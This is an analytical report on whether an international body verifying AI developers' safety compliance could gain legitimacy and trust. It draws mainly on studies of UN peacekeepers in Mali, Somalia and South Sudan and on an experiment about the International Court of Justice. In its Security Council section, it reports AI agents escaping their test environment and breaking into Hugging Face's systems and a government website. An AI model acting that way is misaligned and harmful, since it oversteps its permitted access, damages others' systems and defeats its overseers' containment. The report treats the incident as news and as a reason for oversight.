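# Legitimacy and local trust of international bodies that verify AI developers' compliance

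## What a verification body would do and whose trust it would need

An international verification body for AI would check, under a mandate from several states, whether AI developers follow agreed safety rules. Verification means a check by an outside party, so a company's report on its own conduct does not count. No such body exists. In September 2026 a group of governments asked the members of the United Nations to consider one, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, rejected the idea within days.

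Other fields have had bodies of this kind for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed AI institution to it, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). UN peacekeepers are a looser comparison because inspection is not their main job, but they too are outsiders with limited power to compel anyone, and researchers have spent years asking local people what they think of them. An AI body has no record to study, so judging its prospects has to start from records like these.

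### The call for a new institution

A group of AI experts had asked for something similar before heads of government did. They appealed for "red lines", limits that AI developers and users must not cross. They wanted any global agreement to include a list of prohibitions, "robust, auditable verification mechanisms" and an independent body to oversee it, as Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* reported.

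Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their own version, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September 2026. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which agreed duties would begin, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological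 weapon.

The leaders only ask states to explore, which commits nobody to creating anything. "Enable verification" could mean that the institution sends its own inspectors, licenses outside ones, or only writes down the method. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the call sets up no agency, names no technical thresholds and makes no test compulsory. Governments would have to negotiate all of that. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, still welcomed the call.

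The first list of signatories had 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later the Dutch government also published the text, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted leaders and ministers from 21 countries. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

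Those absences arguably matter more than the 21 countries, because nearly all the companies a verification body would most need to check are headquartered in states not on the list. But the absent governments differ in their views. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. France went further and joined Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, and ten companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, in a "Paris call" on AI safety and security. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and it was still unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

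### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

Two days after the Nordic launch, the 15-member UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, though it had discussed AI several times since 2023. France, which held the presidency, called the meeting. It followed an incident in July, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions over five days. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister told reporters that an OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian government website in June.

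The first speaker was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly decided in August 2025 to set up the panel and a global forum on AI, as WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reported. The panel's 40 experts were to report every year to the forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel is the nearest thing the UN has to an AI body with technical standing, but its members assess evidence and have no power to inspect anybody. Bengio told the Council that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour, and asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting mechanism and licences for frontier AI.

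Three chief executives followed, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives their requests in most detail. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing warnings about vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to proposing a verification body. He called for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share their agents' traces, the complete records of what the agents did. In Xinhua's account, none of the three asked for an agency with its own inspectors.

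Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected the idea on behalf of the US government, telling the UN Security Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He made two arguments. The first was about competence. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", he said, so governments should first build expertise at home and share good practice, as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported. The second was about sovereignty. He said Americans' own representatives would regulate on their behalf, and other countries should do the same for their people. A skilled and well-equipped inspectorate would in time answer the objection about competence, but not the one about sovereignty,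 which applies even to inspectors who never make a mistake.

China's position is less clear. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, and warned against technology cliques that force other countries to use one side's products. Fu also wanted technology giants to accept legal regulation and public oversight, and promoted China's own initiative for global AI governance, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China's support therefore seems to depend on whose framework it is. These reports of Fu's speech don't establish whether Beijing would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese laboratory.

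The two powers do talk about AI. Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, at the White House the next day with AI on the agenda. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) lists three tracks on which AI governance moved that week: a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents, coalitions of like-minded states, and the UN's own processes, which are still young.

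### What inspectors would check

Nobody has written a rulebook for inspectors, but judging by the leaders' and executives' requests, they would check four things: computing sites, training runs, model tests and incident reports. At computing sites, the data centres full of specialised chips on which developers build their models, inspectors would want to know how many chips a site holds, who uses them, and whether that matches what the operator declared. For training runs, the weeks or months of computation in which a developer adjusts a model on huge quantities of data, they would check whether a run stayed within the declared size and whether the developer took the agreed safety steps before continuing. For model tests, they would check whether the developer did the testing before release, under sensible conditions, and whether an outsider who repeats a test gets the same result. They would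 also need to compare incident reports with the underlying logs, and Delangue's agent traces would be useful for this. In a case like the July break-in, the company whose agents caused the damage also holds much of the evidence.

Some of these are easier to see than others. A data centre is a large building, but walking through it reveals little about what the chips are computing, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy. Much therefore depends on how much access inspectors get. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reported Amodei's suggestion that independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's, and engineers have proposed technical methods that would reveal less. Either way, most people outside the inspection team would have to trust its account of what it found.

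### Whose acceptance matters

Believing what a verification body reports is a matter of trust, while letting its inspectors in is more a matter of legitimacy. Legitimacy has two meanings, which people conflate. In the moral sense, a body is legitimate if it has the right to exercise its authority, whatever anyone thinks. In the factual sense, it is legitimate to a given audience if that audience believes it has that right. A government may reject a fair inspectorate for bad reasons, for example, and a population may accept one that has no good claim to obedience. Surveys measure only the belief, and inspectors' access depends on it, so this report uses "legitimacy" in the factual sense unless it specifies the moral one.

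Trust is willingness to rely on a body's conduct or findings without being able to check them. A ministry might accept that an agency has the right to inspect and still doubt its results. A company might rely on an evaluator's findings while denying its right to demand entry. In a United Nations transcript of a meeting on AI governance, one speaker told delegates that trust "cannot be declared through principles alone" and has to be built through evidence, safeguards and cooperation between institutions. This is a claim about what causes trust, and it could be false.

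Legitimacy depends on who is judging, and at least four audiences matter for an AI verification body.

Governments would pay for the body, write its rules, admit its staff and decide what to do with its findings. Their best reason to trust it is that its inspectors could see inside rivals' laboratories, which governments cannot do themselves. But the inspectors could also see inside a government's own laboratories and might take home what they learn. Fu's complaint about cliques adds a worry that the strongest states will write standards that preserve their lead. States without frontier developers would have few secrets to lose but also little means of checking the inspectors' work, which may be why the call that Kenya and Moldova signed mentions access to expertise. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, made a related point when he told the General Assembly that countries should be able to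 audit models themselves "rather than depend on a handful of private actors" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

A developer's executives and staff have different concerns about a verification body. Executives may want one because it would bind competitors as well. The laboratories argue that they are trapped in a race with each other, though Bengio told the Council that the race results from their own choices. Executives also have reason to fear theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Giving inspectors the access an employee has would make inspections more useful but leaks more likely. Staff know where the problems are, but they will probably tell an inspector only if they are sure their manager will not find out. They are also best placed to notice when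 an inspector does not understand the system.

The people who live where an international body works are its host population. For a peacekeeping mission, that can mean millions of people who see foreign soldiers for years. For AI, it would mean the neighbours of data centres and laboratories, who might never notice a visiting inspector. They could welcome an outside check on a powerful company, or resent a foreign official whose report might lead to job losses in the town. They may well also care about the site's electricity and water use and find that the inspectors have no authority over either. It is uncertain how much host populations matter for AI verification, which makes it less certain how far findings about peacekeepers apply.

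The general public will mostly learn about the body through news and politicians. Public acceptance matters because a government that joins has to keep justifying the decision to voters. Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. A body that confirms the dangers could face the same suspicion, especially if it recruits from the laboratories, although it would not be selling anything. Surveys have begun to measure which kinds of AI oversight people would support.

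A single design choice can raise one group's trust and lower another's. Publishing every finding in full would reassure the public but alarm the companies and governments that provided the information. Hiring former AI lab engineers would impress the engineers under inspection, but everyone else might see it as the industry checking itself.

### The properties people argue about

Disputes about whether a verification body deserves trust often concern a few of its properties, including its mandate and its capacity. Its mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states formally give it. Its capacity is the staff, money, skills, equipment and access it has to carry out that mandate. A body can have one without the other. For example, it might have the right to inspect every training run in the world but only thirty staff.

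The difference between impartiality and neutrality matters for inspectors. An impartial body applies the same rules to every party, which can mean acting against one that breaks them. A neutral body takes no side and acts against no party. The UN's 2008 peacekeeping guidelines ask peacekeepers to be impartial towards the parties but not neutral in carrying out their mandate, and compare them to a referee who penalises fouls. An impartial inspectorate that discovered a hidden training run would report it, whichever country it was in, whereas a neutral one would keep quiet. The reported party may well call this bias, and in AI most reports would concern the same few parties. Even rules that apply equally to everyone would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies, because they build most of the frontier models.

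Researchers often use conjoint experiments to find out which properties people care about. In these surveys, people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. A respondent might choose between two imaginary AI agencies that differ in who runs them, whether inspectors can arrive unannounced and whether they publish their findings. Because the features vary at random, researchers can separate the effect of each one from the rest.

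They often report the result as a marginal mean, the average support for all options that share a given feature. When people must pick one of two options, the average across all options is 0.5. A marginal mean of 0.58 for unannounced visits would mean that people chose agencies with such visits 58% of the time, averaged over the agencies' other features. A feature with two equally common versions can score at most 0.75, because sometimes both agencies shown have it and one must be rejected. Choosing between imaginary agencies also has no consequences for the respondent.

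### Five views of where trust comes from

Researchers and practitioners hold roughly five views about what makes people trust an international body. The first is that people trust a body when they see it as impartial, and stop trusting it when it seems to favour a side. The second is that people judge a body more by how its staff visibly behave than by the results it achieves. The third is that trust follows from a strong mandate and enough capacity, because a body that cannot do its job disappoints people however fairly and politely it behaves. The fourth, more sceptical view is that trust depends on national politics, because people take their opinion of an international body from their own leaders, parties and loyalties and pay little attention to the body itself. The fifth, familiar from arms control, is that verification should not depend on trust at all, and that a good system lets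 parties who distrust both each other and the inspectors check the findings for themselves.

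## The view that people trust a body they see as impartial

On this view, people accept an outsider's authority when they expect it to treat them and the other side alike. The political scientist William Nomikos developed this idea for UN peacekeepers in *Local Peace, International Builders* and tested it in Mali, a former French colony in West Africa. The UN and France both sent troops there in 2013, so Malians could compare the two forces. Nomikos studied whether Malians behaved differently depending on which force was watching.

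### How an enforcer changes what neighbours do

*A Micro-Level Theory of UN Peacekeeping*, the theoretical chapter of Nomikos's book, starts with a land dispute between a farmer and a cattle herder from different ethnic groups. Each can keep the peace or attack. If both keep the peace, each gets 0. If only one attacks, the attacker gains b, and the other loses b and also suffers damage k. If both attack, each suffers k. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single encounter, attacking is the better choice whatever the other person does, because it wins b from a peaceful neighbour and avoids losing b to a violent one.

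But neighbours meet again and again. Nomikos assumes that each keeps the peace until the other attacks, and then fights in every later round. An attacker therefore gains b once and loses k from then on. How heavily those later losses weigh depends on δ, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for a person's chance of surviving to the next round. Keeping the peace pays when

δ ≥ b / (b + k)

Now suppose a patrol finds the dispute. It punishes an attacker with probability p, and the punishment costs the attacker c. Keeping the peace then pays when

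δ ≥ (b − pc) / (b + k)

With the values Nomikos uses as an illustration (b = 0.8, k = 0.5 and c = 1), two neighbours keep the peace without a patrol only if δ, the chance that each survives to the next round, is at least 0.62. A patrol that punishes half of all attacks lowers that threshold to 0.23. Neighbours who each have a 0.4 chance of surviving would therefore fight without the patrol and keep the peace with it.

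A patrol is biased if the two sides face different probabilities of punishment. Suppose that, with the same values, the patrol punishes half of the farmer's attacks and none of the herder's. The farmer still has reason to keep the peace as long as the herder does. But the herder again needs a δ of 0.62 to keep the peace and has only 0.4, so the herder will attack. The farmer expects this and fights too, because a farmer who stays peaceful when attacked loses 1.3, while one who fights back loses 1.0, including the expected punishment. The patrol is as strong as before but prevents no attacks, because it doesn't deter the herder and the farmer knows that.

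The probabilities in this model are beliefs, so a fair patrol that the farmer wrongly thinks is biased fails in the same way. A neutral patrol also fails, because p is then zero for both sides, as if there were no patrol. Because p and c multiply, even a fair patrol changes little if it rarely comes or can barely punish anyone.

A biased enforcer can sometimes help if it favours the side that already prefers peace, because its threat then falls on the side that would otherwise attack. Some scholars also argue that a biased intervener has leverage over the side it favours and more reason to stay when things get difficult. Nomikos replies that it has no special leverage over anyone else, and that these arguments apply better to negotiations between leaders than to disputes between villagers. Biased intervention can also fail for reasons that have little to do with perception. According to a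 summary by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Jason Hartwig's study of Somalia attributes the failure to the gap in local government that opens when outsiders drive out rebels and put nothing in their place.

### The trust game in Bamako

Nomikos chose the UN as his impartial enforcer and France as his biased one. He interviewed 48 local leaders, as he describes in *Ethnic Conflict and International Intervention in Mali*, and concluded from these interviews and from colonial history that most Malians thought France favoured the Tuareg, a minority some of whom had fought for a separate state. France's air strikes had worsened its reputation. Malians saw the UN as fairer.

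In February and March 2016 he recruited 512 non-Tuareg Malians in eight randomly chosen neighbourhoods on the south-eastern side of Bamako, the capital, to play a trust game. As he reports in *Individual Peace*, each participant received 1,000 West African francs, about an average day's wage. An interviewer showed them a photograph of a Tuareg man, told them his name and ethnicity, and left them alone to decide how much of the money to send him. The organisers would double whatever they sent, and the man would then decide how much to return. Participants therefore profited from sending money only if the man returned more than half of the doubled sum.

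Nomikos randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group had no enforcer. Another learned that two UN officers elsewhere in the building would look at both payments and impose a fine of 500 francs if either was too low. The last group heard the same about two French officers. The number of officers, their distance and the fine were identical, so a participant who cared only about an enforcer's capacity had no reason to treat the UN and French officers differently.

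In fact there were no officers in the building, and Nomikos had programmed the partner's moves in advance. He explains in *Research Design* that he didn't want real Tuareg players to face hostility or participants to face real peacekeepers. Nobody paid a fine, and everyone received 1,500 francs and an explanation of the game.

Participants with no enforcer sent 601 francs on average. Those with French officers sent 631, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those with UN officers sent 797, about a third more than those with no enforcer and a quarter more than those with French officers.

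After participants had made their choice, Nomikos asked how much they thought their partner would send back. The average guess was 556 francs with UN officers and 452 with French ones. The theory predicts a lower guess with French officers, because someone who thinks the French would let a Tuareg cheat should expect less from him. People who send more can expect more back, so Nomikos also calculated each expected return as a share of the doubled money, which averaged 51% for the UN and 42% for France. Both gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because they narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The second also seems to depend on how one takes the average, since dividing the average expected return by the average doubled payment gives about 35% for both enforcers.

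Fear of a fine does not easily explain why participants sent more, even though the officers would check their payments too. French officers could fine them just as easily, and participants who believed that the French favoured the Tuareg should, if anything, have feared them more. But French officers barely raised the payments. This fits the idea that people care mostly about whether an enforcer will hold the other side to the deal.

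It's harder to be sure that favouritism was the problem with the French. Someone who resented them for colonising Mali might have ignored their officers without thinking about the Tuareg. In interviews after the game, several participants mentioned favouritism. A 28-year-old man who had sent only 400 francs under French officers said France was not impartial because "it helps the Tuareg". But the interviewers had raised impartiality themselves with at least some participants, which may have prompted these answers.

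### Who responded, and who was missing

The UN officers made the most difference to people who had little reason to trust a Tuareg partner. Among participants who thought at least half of Tuareg Malians shared the separatists' opinions, the average payment was 561 francs with no enforcer and 795 with the UN. Among those who thought fewer did, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Nomikos found the same pattern when he compared people with and without a close Tuareg friend, and people who did and didn't trust national politicians. People who already expect fair treatment don't need an enforcer. If this holds elsewhere, an impartial inspectorate would be most useful between rivals, who are also the hardest to convince that it is impartial.

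Nomikos also expected people who often saw or spoke to peacekeepers to respond more strongly. The UN raised payments by 68% among people with frequent contact and by about 30% among everyone else. But people with frequent contact sent less when there was no enforcer, and the gain in francs did not grow with contact, so this is weak support for the idea that familiarity builds trust.

The experiment's largest gap is that every participant was non-Tuareg. The theory requires both sides to expect equal punishment, but the game measured only one side's expectations. A UN patrol that looked fair to the majority might have seemed to the Tuareg to side with the government, especially since, as Nomikos acknowledges, the UN usually favours the elected government in peace negotiations.

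The participants also came from a single city. Most were men, their average age was 26, and 68% saw UN peacekeepers often or all the time, so they could easily believe that UN officers were in the next room. A fine of half a day's wage is small compared with losing one's land to an armed neighbour. The game took place seven years before Mali's military government expelled the UN mission, so it reflects the UN's reputation in 2016, which may have worsened since.

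### The 2017 survey

Some of these gaps are smaller in a survey experiment that Nomikos ran in the second half of 2017. Interviewers visited people at home, which brought in more women, and they covered 12 villages in central Mali as well as 8 neighbourhoods of Bamako. All 874 respondents heard about a land dispute between two families from different ethnic groups. Some heard nothing more, while others heard that a patrol of two UN peacekeepers, or two French ones, had come across the dispute. Among respondents who heard of no patrol, 42% thought violence was likely. With a French patrol 39% thought so, which is not significantly different, and with a UN patrol 19% did.

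Nomikos then asked what people thought of the two forces. Nearly 80% said that UN peacekeepers did not favour any ethnic group, while fewer than 40% said the same of French soldiers. Opinions of the two forces did not clearly differ on any other characteristic he asked about.

Nomikos also estimated how much of the UN's advantage came from people seeing it as impartial. The UN patrol lowered the share of people expecting violence by 18 percentage points compared with the French patrol, and perceived impartiality accounted for about 4 of those points. That is a small part for a theory centred on impartiality. Something else about the UN or France produced the other 14 points, and Nomikos could not tell from his questions what it was. The true share could be larger, because a single yes-or-no question is a crude measure of whether someone thinks a force is fair. It could also be smaller, because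 Nomikos could randomise the patrol's flag but not people's opinion of it, and a respondent who simply likes the UN may call it impartial and expect it to succeed for the same reason.

### A rival's judge at the International Court of Justice

In great-power politics, each side suspects the other's citizens of serving their own government. In *Erosion of International Organizations’ Legitimacy under Superpower Rivalry* (2024), the political scientists Enze Han and Xiaojun Li tested whether that suspicion can damage an international body. Their test case was the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, where 15 judges from different countries decide disputes between states.

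In August 2020 Han and Li recruited 1,451 Americans online and explained how the court works. Everyone then read about an invented case in which another country had sued the United States for breaking international law. The judges split seven to seven, and the court's president cast the deciding vote against the United States. Han and Li made the United States lose because people seldom question a court that rules in their favour. A control group learned nothing about the president's nationality. A second group learned that the president was Chinese and saw a photograph. A third group learned that the president came from Jamaica, Japan, Russia, Uganda or the United Kingdom, chosen at random.

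Respondents then said how much they agreed with four statements, such as that the court is necessary and should go on making rulings. Han and Li combined the answers into a legitimacy score from 0 to 1. A Chinese president lowered the score by 7.4 percentage points. Presidents from the other five countries made no detectable difference. People who already strongly supported the court did not change their minds, so the drop came from lukewarm supporters. Most respondents still considered the court legitimate, even though it had just ruled against their country.

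Han and Li use the result for the Russian judge to argue that the damage comes from China's position as a rival superpower, since Americans also see Russia as a threat and it too has an authoritarian government. But the five nationalities shared one group, so relatively few people saw a Russian judge, and a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

Han and Li repeated the experiment in April 2021 with 659 Americans and found a similar drop. At the same time, they asked 667 people in Britain about a case that Britain had lost, and the Chinese judge made no difference. British opinion of China had also reached a low, so dislike of China alone probably doesn't explain the American result. Neither of these later surveys included judges from other countries for comparison.

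Han and Li attribute about a third of the drop to a belief that the ruling was unfair and a quarter to a belief that the court was undemocratic, though, as in Mali, nobody could randomise those beliefs. The facts of the case, the votes and the procedure were the same for everyone, so respondents' view of the court changed only because of who cast the last vote. This wasn't necessarily prejudice. Han and Li cite a 2005 study by Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo, which found strong evidence that the court's real judges favour the countries that appoint them.

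A deciding vote against one's own country is an extreme case, and Han and Li warn that a Chinese member on an organisation's board would probably matter less. They also expect Chinese citizens to distrust bodies that Washington controls, such as the World Bank, but they did not test this. That prediction is as important for an AI verification body as the American finding, because a team that reassured Washington might alarm Beijing.

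### Staff, name or record

People could see a body as impartial because of its staff, its name or what it has done. The Bamako game cannot separate these causes, since "French officer" and "UN officer" differ in all three. Han and Li's experiment can isolate the effect of staff, because it varied the nationality of the court's president while the court's name and conduct stayed the same.

Nomikos also found signs of a staff effect inside the UN mission, though with weaker methods. In *Communal Peace* he first compared the two sides of the border between Mali and Burkina Faso. He estimated that the chance of communal violence breaking out in a given 10-kilometre square in a month was 15% on the Malian side, where the UN patrolled, and 32% on the other side, where it didn't. The comparison suggests that patrols help but doesn't show why.

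He then compared UN troops from Togo and Senegal in Mopti, a region of central Mali. The Fulani, an important minority in Mopti, have more political influence in Senegal than in Togo, so he expected people in Mopti to see the Senegalese troops as less impartial. In his model, the monthly chance of communal violence in an area falls from 14% to 2% as the number of Togolese troops rises from 0 to 500. More Senegalese troops make no significant difference, although both contingents served in the same UN mission.

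That doesn't prove that villagers thought the Senegalese were biased. Nomikos inferred the villagers' opinion from the soldiers' nationality, and the Togolese may have been better at the work or had easier postings. He found no consistent pattern in the northern region of Kidal, where the Fulani matter less, and he takes this as support for his explanation. But Kidal was in the middle of an insurgency, and a pattern could disappear there for many reasons.

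The wider data in *International Peace* have a similar weakness, because Nomikos again had to use peacekeepers' nationality as a stand-in for what local people believed. Across UN missions in sub-Saharan Africa, areas with more peacekeepers from African countries outside the region had less communal violence, while peacekeepers from neighbouring or Western countries made no clear difference. Violence also fell as the total number of troops rose, but having a base made little difference once he accounted for troop numbers, so impartial staff evidently have to be present in some numbers.

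Some preferences about staff have little to do with impartiality. In *Race Representation and the Legitimacy of International Organizations*, researchers told people in three countries that an international organisation's leader was Black. Black respondents then considered the organisation more legitimate, while white respondents' opinions changed little. Neither group learned whether the leader treated people equally. If people favour a body because someone like them runs it, part of the apparent demand for fairness is a demand for representation. A body can meet that demand by hiring from many countries, but it would then also employ citizens of rival countries.

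Nomikos attributes much of people's trust in UN peacekeepers to the UN name. The UN has 193 members and rotates troops from many countries, so people who distrust one contingent need not distrust the whole force. He calls this a "veil" of multilateralism. Some participants in Bamako reasoned this way, and one said he preferred the UN because it was an institution created to keep the peace. But trust in a name also depends partly on past conduct. Malians distrusted the French name because of how France had treated different groups under colonial rule and how its forces had fought since 2013. Nomikos thinks such opinions rarely change during a mission, because soldiers and residents seldom get to know each other as individuals.

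This would make a good reputation last, but he also believes that the UN could lose its own. In the book's *Conclusion* he warns against sending peacekeepers to fight insurgents and calls sexual abuse by peacekeepers perhaps the greatest crisis in local peacekeeping. In the 2017 survey, 7% of respondents said that UN peacekeepers had sexually exploited women in their village, and the same share said this about French troops. The UN still had a far better reputation for impartiality than the French troops, so people may judge misconduct and favouritism separately, at least when few report misconduct.

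The effect of a body's record is the hardest of the three to judge from this evidence, because neither Nomikos nor Han and Li told people about an enforcer's or a judge's past decisions. An inspectorate's record would matter a great deal if governments accused it of serving one state. An American who learned that the Chinese judge had often voted against China might have thought better of the court, or might not have believed it.

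## The view that people judge visible conduct more than results

According to Khadka and Gelot (2026), in *Legitimacy in Peacekeeping*, people who live alongside a peacekeeping mission judge it mostly by its visible conduct. They see whether the soldiers patrol, whether they come when there is trouble, and how they behave when they get there. Residents rarely read the mission's mandate or know what its soldiers lack the vehicles, information or permission to do.

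Prabin Khadka of the University of Essex and Linnéa Gelot of the Swedish Defence University point out that nobody can promise protection in a war zone, so people can't tell from an attack whether the peacekeepers tried to stop it. People instead look for signs of effort, presence and restraint, and compare them with what they think peacekeepers ought to do. Khadka and Gelot call a good match "normative alignment". People who see this alignment keep supporting the mission and giving it information even after it fails to protect them. Without it, the mission's legitimacy drops sharply, even if the troops have abused nobody.

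Nomikos was less hopeful because he thought opinions of a force rarely change during a mission. If Khadka and Gelot are right, a body can earn legitimacy through its staff's daily conduct. That would matter to an AI inspectorate, because outsiders could watch its inspectors come and go but could seldom tell what the inspectors had missed.

### Three experiments in Somalia and South Sudan

Khadka and Gelot worked with local partners to interview about 3,000 civilians in person, in five cities each in South Sudan and Somalia. South Sudan had a UN mission, and Somalia had an African Union mission that was fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab alongside the Somali army. These seem to be the 2021 surveys in 160 communities that Gelot and Khadka described in 2023 in *Local Perceptions of Robust Protection of Civilians in UNMISS and AMISOM*.

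The first was a conjoint experiment with invented peacekeeping units, which differed in how often they patrolled, how often they used force to protect civilians, and how much they dealt with local people. The table gives the average support (marginal mean) for each feature.

| Feature of the unit | South Sudan | Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols: almost never → 2–3 times a week | 37.9% → 59.4% | 45.5% → 53.2% |
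| Force: never → always | 42.5% → 55.9% | 53.2% → 47.6% |
| Contact with civilians: rarely → most of the time | 48.6% → 51.4% | 48.3% → 51.8% |

Patrols affected support most in both countries, though nearly three times as much in South Sudan as in Somalia. Contact changed support by only about three points in either country. Force raised support in South Sudan and lowered it in Somalia.

In the second experiment, Khadka and Gelot compared people's views of how peacekeepers do respond and how they should respond when civilians are injured, killed or displaced. South Sudanese wanted a stronger response than they saw to all three kinds of harm. Somalis thought the African Union troops responded actively and wanted them to show more restraint. The UN mission's most persistent form of protection in South Sudan, Gelot and Khadka note, had been guarding sites where people sheltered, but most of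 the population lived outside those sites.

The third experiment compared peacekeepers with other armed forces that people knew. In South Sudan, 57.9% trusted the UN mission to protect civilians, 28.9% trusted the national army and 15% trusted the main armed opposition. In Somalia, 93% trusted the national army, 72.9% trusted the African Union mission and 70.6% trusted American forces.

The South Sudanese answers give the theory some support, since most people trusted a mission they also thought was doing too little. But they may have trusted it mainly because the alternatives were the two armies that had fought the civil war around them, and the ranking doesn't show why people trusted the mission.

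### Too much force, or too little

Khadka and Gelot's experiments do not show that people generally prefer restraint. In South Sudan, units that always used force did 13 points better than units that never did. In Somalia, units that always used force did worse, but the difference was less than half as large. Khadka and Gelot's summary, that greater reliance on force goes with lower support, is true of Somalia but not of South Sudan.

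Gelot and Khadka's 2023 account fits the numbers better. They concluded that a mission loses support when people think it uses too much force or too little. The African Union mission had harmed civilians during offensives. Clan militias had joined some of these operations, and their rivals took revenge when the peacekeepers and the Somali army could not hold the ground. Khadka also found, in a 2025 article, that peacekeepers used lethal violence against civilians mainly after a bomb had killed some of their own, which suggests revenge. In South Sudan, the complaint was that commanders and units avoided risk.

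The more defensible claim is that people want conduct that matches their expectations, which differ from place to place. But this claim can fit almost any result. If support rises with force, one can say people expected force, and if it falls, that they expected restraint. Khadka and Gelot partly avoid this problem because they asked about expectations separately, and in both countries the answers were consistent with the choices between units. But "should they respond more strongly?" and "would you prefer the unit that uses more force?" are nearly the same question. A better test would measure expectations in many communities first, then check whether people trust the real mission more where its conduct comes closer to those expectations.

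Other researchers also regard the matter as open. The organisers of a June 2026 roundtable at the British International Studies Association (BISA) wrote that scholars know surprisingly little about how local communities perceive the force peacekeepers use to protect them.

### Can people tell effort from results?

Khadka and Gelot claim that conduct matters and that it matters more than results. The conjoint experiment tests only the first claim, because none of the three features describes a result. Respondents did not have to choose between a unit that patrolled constantly while attacks continued and a unit that rarely appeared in a town that stayed safe. A preference for the first unit would be strong evidence for the theory.

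People may have chosen the units with more patrols because they expected those units to prevent more attacks, just as Malians in Nomikos's 2017 survey expected less violence when they heard of a UN patrol. The question about force has the same problem. It described force used to protect civilians, so respondents who chose it may simply have wanted protection. Khadka and Phayal (2022) had themselves treated results as a possible source of trust in their survey of 700 people in three Somali cities, which asked about local security and the economy. They also suggested that the mere presence of peacekeepers signals a commitment to peace, which is closer to the view that people judge effort.

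For Bakonyi and Flaspöler (2025), in *Peacekeeping and Protection*, local partner organisations interviewed 77 civilians in Somalia and 63 in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2020 and 2023. About half of the Somalis said that the African Union troops had improved security in their first years, and they cited results: al-Shabaab had left the cities, shops stayed open until midnight, hospitals worked through the night, and there were new roads and tall buildings.

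The complaints that followed were largely about conduct. Interviewees in all four Somali cities said that the peacekeepers now stayed in their camps, mostly at the airports, while Somali soldiers patrolled, ran the checkpoints and died. One man in Kismayo said that the foreign soldiers earned 1,000 dollars "just" for staying in camp, while regional troops might wait months for their pay. Some people believed that the peacekeepers wanted the insecurity to last because their salaries depended on it.

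So far this fits Khadka and Gelot's view that people look for effort, but these Somalis also inferred effort from results. Bakonyi and Flaspöler report that people question peacekeepers' motives because armed groups keep attacking despite the peacekeepers' presence. Most of the Somalis wanted the mission to leave, and the reason they gave most often was that it had not defeated al-Shabaab despite its large salaries and outside support. A community may forgive a failed rescue if it believes the soldiers tried, but after years of attacks fewer people are likely to believe they did. Visible effort can probably protect a mission's legitimacy only for a while.

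The interviews also help to explain why 93% of Somalis trusted their own army. It was present and took risks, and people credited it with most of their day-to-day safety, so it did well on both conduct and results. One man added that if a Somali soldier wrongs you, you can complain to his family or clan, whereas the foreigners are strangers. Some of the reported trust may be politeness or caution, as people in cities that the army helps to control may not want to criticise it to an interviewer. A few did criticise it, including a young man in Mogadishu who described how government forces had detained him and two friends for two nights.

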